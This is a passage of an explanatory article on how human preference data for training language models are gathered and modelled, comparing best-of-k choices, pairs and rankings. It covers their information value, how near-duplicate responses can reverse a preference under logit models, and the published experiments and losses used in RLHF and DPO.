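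The best size depends heavily on how fast mistakes increase with the number of options. If people make mistakes 5 percent of the time regardless of size, the best sizes for the three fixed times are three, five and seven. For nearly tied options, we can use Fisher information instead of bits. If γ stays the same for every k, the best sizes are again two, three and four. If γ falls as options are added, smaller questions do even better.

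## Choices and rankings in the training of language models

A person who judges a language model's responses has to read the prompt before comparing them. An early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), therefore asked about four responses at a time. Hired labellers read each text once and picked the best of four continuations or summaries.

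They used these choices to train a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to a response y to the prompt x. Training minimises

loss = − average of log [exp(r(x, chosen response)) / Σ exp(r(x, yᵢ))], summing over the four responses

This is the logit model with γ = 1, so it assumes IIA. (The formula in the paper omits the minus sign.) They then trained the language model, a version of GPT-2, to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

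Ziegler and colleagues found that about 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of a language model's text. When the goal was to continue a story in a positive tone, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88 percent of the time. Collecting 20,000 choices made almost no difference. Training models to summarize took 60,000 choices, and the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspect that some people comparing summaries checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

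The hired labellers often disagreed with the researchers. On four-way choices about tone and about summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing. They agreed with the labellers only 38 percent of the time on tone and 46 percent on the summaries.

### Why developers moved to pairs

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the same group (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had labellers compare two summaries of a Reddit post on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. On one set of pairs, researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and labellers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time.

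We can't compare these rates directly with the earlier ones, because guessing gives 50 percent agreement on pairs. But we can convert them into bits if we assume that each response is equally likely to be the best, people make mistakes independently, and a mistaken person is equally likely to pick any of the other responses.

| Who answered | Question | Agreement with researchers | Implied accuracy | Bits per answer |
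|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2019 | Best of four | 60% | 76% | 0.83 |
| Researchers, 2020 | Pair | 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Hired labellers, 2019 (Reddit) | Best of four | 46% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Hired labellers, 2020 | Pair | 77% | 90% | 0.53 |

When researchers answered, a choice among four options gave more than twice as much information as a choice between two. But hired labellers in the 2019 project gave less information when choosing among four options than those in the 2020 project gave when choosing between two. The summaries and the labellers both changed between the projects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of options. Stiennon and colleagues credit their better data to other changes. They sent labellers large batches between rounds of training instead of collecting answers continuously, and gave them detailed instructions and regular feedback.

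Other developers had practical reasons to prefer pairs. Meta chose them mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Its labellers also rated how much better the chosen response was on a four-point scale, and Meta used the rating in the loss:

loss = − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the margin m is larger when the labeller reports a bigger difference between the two responses, so training pushes the reward model's scores for them further apart. A best-of-four answer does not record how strongly the labeller prefers the chosen response. Visitors to the public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) see responses from two anonymous models and vote on which is better. Its designers wanted voting to be easy and judged that comparisons would be more consistent across many people than absolute scores.

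The length of the prompt also affects whether it is worth showing more options. In OpenAI's summary data, a post averages 336 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a summary averages 35, so showing four summaries instead of two adds only 17 percent to the reading. In Meta's data, prompts average 31 tokens and responses 234, so going from two responses to four adds 94 percent, or about 45 percent if the labeller also rereads the earlier conversation. When options are nearly tied, a four-way choice is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.5 times as long as a pairwise question. If time is proportional to reading, larger questions suit summaries much better than chat.

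In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI had labellers compare up to three pairs drawn from three summaries of the same text, because much of the effort went into reading the source text. OpenAI accepted that these answers would be more correlated.

### Rankings broken into pairs

OpenAI returned to offering more options per question for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. They broke each ranking into all the pairs it implies, 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. With 33,000 training prompts, this gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

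At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, as if they came from separate questions, and the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, learning details of the training examples that did not help it judge new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on that response eight separate times.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scores each response once, and a single training step uses the average loss over the pairs:

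loss = − [1 / (k(k − 1)/2)] Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

This improved accuracy on new data and also saved computation, since nine responses need nine scores instead of 72.

Averaging also gives every prompt the same weight, however many responses the labeller ranked. This gives long rankings too little weight, because under the Plackett-Luce model with equal utilities, a ranking of nine responses carries 3.2 times as much Fisher information as a ranking of four. Summing over the pairs without averaging would give the ranking of nine six times the weight, which is too much.

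The labellers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Reward models trained on the preferences of four out of five groups of labellers correctly predicted 72.4 percent of those groups' preferences and 69.6 percent of the fifth group's.

### How a larger question can reverse a preference

Best-of-k choices have a risk that pairwise choices and rankings broken into pairs do not. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a program that guesses people's favourite pet. Half of the people like dogs and half like cats. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each wins half the time. If the program adds "feline", the dog lovers still pick "dog", but the cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline". "Dog" then gets 1/2 of the choices, and the other two get 1/4 each. Under a logit model, these shares imply that "dog" is twice as good as "cat", although the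 two animals are equally popular.

Near-duplicates can also reverse a majority preference, as when two similar daytime flights split 60 votes evenly and each lost to an overnight flight with 40. Xu and colleagues apply the same split to two kinds of response, and the logit model gives the less popular kind a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

Xu and colleagues tested this with a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt was a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tends to answer in a short sentence, while GPT-4 adds some background. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate labellers. In 30 percent of cases they asked it to pick the best response for someone who wanted a concise answer, and in the other 70 percent for someone who wanted to learn more. The simulated labellers picked a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the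 time, whether the options included one or three of them.

One reward model was trained on 800 pairs of responses and another on 800 four-way questions, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On new pairs, the first model predicted the choice about 70 percent of the time. The second was right less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

A short calculation explains the reversal. In pairs, the odds of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 are 3 to 7. Under IIA, one GPT-3.5 response facing three from GPT-4 should therefore win 3/(3 + 7 + 7 + 7), or 12.5 percent of the time. It actually wins 30 percent, because the three GPT-4 responses divide the same 70 percent among themselves and get about 23 percent each. The logit model can explain a share of 30 percent only by giving GPT-3.5 a higher reward, with odds of 9 to 7 over each rival. (Xu and colleagues' closing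 example starts from 40 percent and states that IIA would raise this share to two thirds. The formula lowers it to 2/11, or 18 percent.)

They also prove a general condition for the reversal. If both kinds of response had equal rewards, then under the logit model people would choose each kind in proportion to its share of the options. The popular kind therefore gets the lower reward if the percentage of people who prefer it is smaller than its average share of the responses in questions that contain both kinds. In their simulation, the language model writes the popular kind 80 percent of the time, so its average share in mixed questions is 50 percent for pairs, 60 percent for sets of three and 66 percent for sets of four. If 60 percent of people prefer the popular kind, it gets the higher reward with pairs but the lower reward with sets of four. The problem is worse when the language model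 already writes mostly what people want.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model, can fail in the same way. Two other methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration, can fail even with pairs, because they compare the probabilities the language model gives individual responses. In one example, 60 percent of people prefer an idea with 10 possible wordings, and 40 percent prefer an idea with 100. A model trained with inclusive learning would express the more popular idea only 13 percent of the time.

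### Testing the remedies

We can apply several possible remedies to the Oppenheimer example, where the correct result is that 70 percent of people prefer the GPT-4 response in a pair. The table gives the percentage each method would predict with unlimited data, assuming every simulated labeller is indifferent among responses of the same kind.

| Responses shown | Answer collected | How the analyst uses it | Predicted preference for GPT-4 |
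|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | Best | Logit | 70% |
| One GPT-3.5, three GPT-4 | Best | Logit | 44% |
| One GPT-3.5, three GPT-4 | Best | Winner-against-loser pairs | 44% |
| Two of each | Best | Logit | 70% |
| One GPT-3.5, three GPT-4 | Full ranking | All pairs, as in InstructGPT | 70% |
| One GPT-3.5, three GPT-4 | Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 80% |

Converting a larger choice into pairs, which Xu and colleagues suggest might be more robust, doesn't help here. In 100 choices, GPT-3.5 wins 30 times and beats three GPT-4 responses each time, for 90 wins. In the other 70 choices, a GPT-4 response wins and beats GPT-3.5 once, for 70 wins, so the odds are again 9 to 7.

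Rankings do help, because people who want background put all three GPT-4 responses above the GPT-3.5 one. In 100 rankings, GPT-4 gets 210 wins and GPT-3.5 gets 90, which gives the correct odds. The full Plackett-Luce likelihood gets the order right but exaggerates the difference, because it treats the successive choices in a ranking as independent even though they all reflect one person's taste.

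Balanced sets also work, but the system has to identify which responses appeal to the same people. This is easy when the responses come from two models with different styles. It is harder when all four come from one model and three happen to express one idea and the fourth another. Removing near-duplicates before asking raises the same difficulty, since two responses can express the same idea with few words in common. If the system finds all the near-duplicates, the Oppenheimer question becomes an ordinary choice between two responses.

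Another option is a model without IIA. The nested logit puts similar options into groups, called nests. The chance that a person chooses from a given nest is proportional to

[Σ exp(u/λ)]^λ, summing over the options in the nest

If λ is 1, this is the ordinary logit model. If λ is close to 0, several equally good options in a nest count as one. With three GPT-4 responses in a nest, the estimated advantage of GPT-4 is

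ln(7/3) − λ ln 3

The reward difference is positive only if λ is below 0.77. The analyst can't learn λ from these four-way questions alone, because many combinations of λ and the reward difference fit the same 70 percent. Adding some two-way questions shows that the reward difference is ln(7/3), so λ must be close to 0.

### How similar responses affect real comparisons

Xu and colleagues used one prompt and simulated labellers with sharply divided tastes, so their experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how similarity affects comparisons among many chatbots. They had four language models choose the best of three answers to each of 200 prompts. Some questions included answers from two related models, such as two versions of Llama, and one unrelated model. In others, another unrelated model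 of similar strength replaced one of the related pair.

Under IIA, this replacement should not change the odds between the outsider and the remaining related model. Across all prompts combined, the outsider's odds were about 10 percent higher when both related models were present, a shift of 0.10 in log-odds (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.16). If the two related answers had been perfect duplicates, like "cat" and "feline", the odds would have doubled, a shift of 0.69.

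Much of the shift may come from related models doing well on the same prompts. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift was 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. The within-prompt figure is more relevant to training because reward models compare responses to the same prompt. But samples from one language model may resemble each other more than answers from two related models do, so the effect in training could be larger. In a dataset where people rated two to four answers on one screen, the shift was clear only for two versions of Claude 2.

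Pairs have a milder version of the problem. In 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, people separated related models more sharply than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. Votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry model would predict if the score gap were 37 percent larger. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

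Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, training on unlimited data finds the scores whose predictions are closest, on average, to people's actual preferences. Pairs that appear more often in the dataset count for more in that average, so two developers who ask the same people about different pairs could end up with different scores.

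### Training on choices and rankings directly

Developers can also train on larger answers without breaking them up. Zhu and colleagues' K-wise loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking. It sums one term for each successive choice, and the first term is Ziegler and colleagues' loss. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the four rewards up or down at the start of training, when they are all equal.

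| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| K-wise, full ranking | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| All pairs, averaged | +0.25 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

The K-wise loss pushes the worst response down hardest because it loses at every stage. Averaging the pairs treats the top and the bottom of the ranking alike. The best-of-four loss pushes the second-best response down as much as the worst, because the answer doesn't show which of the two is better.

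Yuxuan Tang and Yifan Feng apply this approach to DPO in *Beyond Pairwise*. In DPO, the reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the original one, and β controls how far they may differ. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, puts it into any suitable model of choices or partial rankings. They test the logit model and a Mallows model, which uses only the order of the responses. The Mallows model gives each response a probability of being chosen proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of better responses in the question and φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, the probabilities for four responses, from best to worst, are 53, 27, 13 and 7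 percent.

This Mallows model doesn't satisfy IIA, because the odds between two responses depend on how many others rank between them. But it doesn't account for similarity between responses, and it would still get the Oppenheimer example wrong. For a given φ, the best-fitting order is the one with the lowest average d. The average is 1.4 with GPT-3.5 first and 1.6 with it last.

Tang and Feng generated several responses to each prompt and had an existing reward model judge them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the results on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-controlled figure adjusts for answer length.

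| Training method | Answer used | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (DPO) | Pair | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| Logit | Best response | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Logit | Best two, in order | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows | Pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows | Best response | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows | Best two, in order | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
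| SimPO | Pair | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 |

With the logit model, moving from pairs to choices of the best response in a larger set raised the ordinary AlpacaEval score by eight points but left the length-controlled score almost unchanged, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. The Mallows model with pairs did nearly as well as the logit model with larger sets, or better, so changing the choice model mattered about as much as changing the question. SimPO, a pairwise method that adjusts for response length, had the best length-controlled score.

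On a second model, Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows model with the best two responses beat DPO on the ordinary AlpacaEval score (59.8 to 56.1) but lost on the length-controlled one (55.6 to 58.0). A later version of *Beyond Pairwise* adds experiments with Mistral-7B-Instruct and reports that the method consistently beats competitive alternatives. Since a reward model supplied the feedback, these experiments test how well a system can learn from larger answers, but can't show whether people would give those answers quickly or accurately enough.

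### Choosing which responses to show

Developers choose the responses that people compare partly by choosing which model writes them. In one version of their experiment, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting choices about the language model's latest responses while it trained. Labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts 71 percent of the time over those of a model whose reward model was trained only on responses from the original language model. On the style tasks, the two did equally well. Meta also collected new comparisons with each version of Llama 2, so that the reward model would stay accurate on the responses it had to score.

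But responses from one up-to-date model can be hard to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only about 65 percent of the time when comparing two varied summaries from the same trained model. They agreed about 80 percent of the time when comparing a less trained model's summary with one written by a person. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 81 percent of labellers' choices in its own test data when they called one response significantly better, and 55 percent when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

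Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties of a dataset that determine how quickly a system can learn from pairs. One is the margin, or how clearly people prefer one response to the other. The other is connectivity. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the answers alone can't place all four on one scale. A single four-way question connects all of them, as does a chain of three pairs. Reward models can also apply what they learn about one response to similar ones, so missing comparisons matter less when responses share features.

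Several developers filter out less clear comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing examples whose responses were similar. For the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair, and the developers discarded pairs on which even the three closest judgments differed widely. Stiennon and colleagues, however, found that labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still made the reward model more accurate.

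These filters apply after someone has spent time on the question. Active selection is meant to avoid asking it, as Lee and colleagues' method did in their tests on real text.

An assistant can use the same idea to question its own user. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she wants concise answers and a 70 percent chance that she wants background. If she makes no mistakes, her choice between one response of each kind gives 0.88 bits of information. Adding two more responses with background doesn't change this, because she would choose among the three at random. An assistant that maximizes information gain therefore has no reason to add them, while one that maximizes volume removal would ask the larger question, which scores 0.75 against 0.42 for the smaller one.

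The assistant also avoids the reversal in Xu and colleagues' experiment because it estimates each user's taste separately instead of using one reward for everyone. But this calculation requires a list of possible preferences.

Developers can collect answers from users during ordinary use at little cost, but they have less control over how carefully people answer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users two responses from different language models and using the difference between the models to filter the users' answers. If one model is better, a user who compares the responses carefully should choose its responses more often than a user who clicks at random.

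### What developers disclose

Pairs are the most common format in published work, but some developers still collect rankings. Llama 3's training data contain two or three ranked responses per prompt. For its tool-use training, annotators chose between two messages or, if both had major problems, edited one. ByteDance's labellers compared several responses on a five-point scale to train the reward model for Seed1.5-VL, which handles images and text. According to *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), existing reward models first ranked the responses to guide the labellers. This saves time but could lead labellers to repeat a reward model's mistakes.

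ByteDance also built rankings without labellers, using prompts with known answers. It ranked correct responses in the required format first, incorrect responses in that format second, and incorrect responses in the wrong format last.

People also make best-of-k choices outside labelling projects. Xu and colleagues describe customer-service software in which a language model suggests several replies and a human agent sends one or writes another. A developer who trains on those choices could face the duplicate problem, because several suggestions may make the same point.

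For some leading models, even the amount of preference data is unknown. Anthropic's published datasets from 2022 contain about 160,000 pairs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figures on how much human preference data the company used in its later work.
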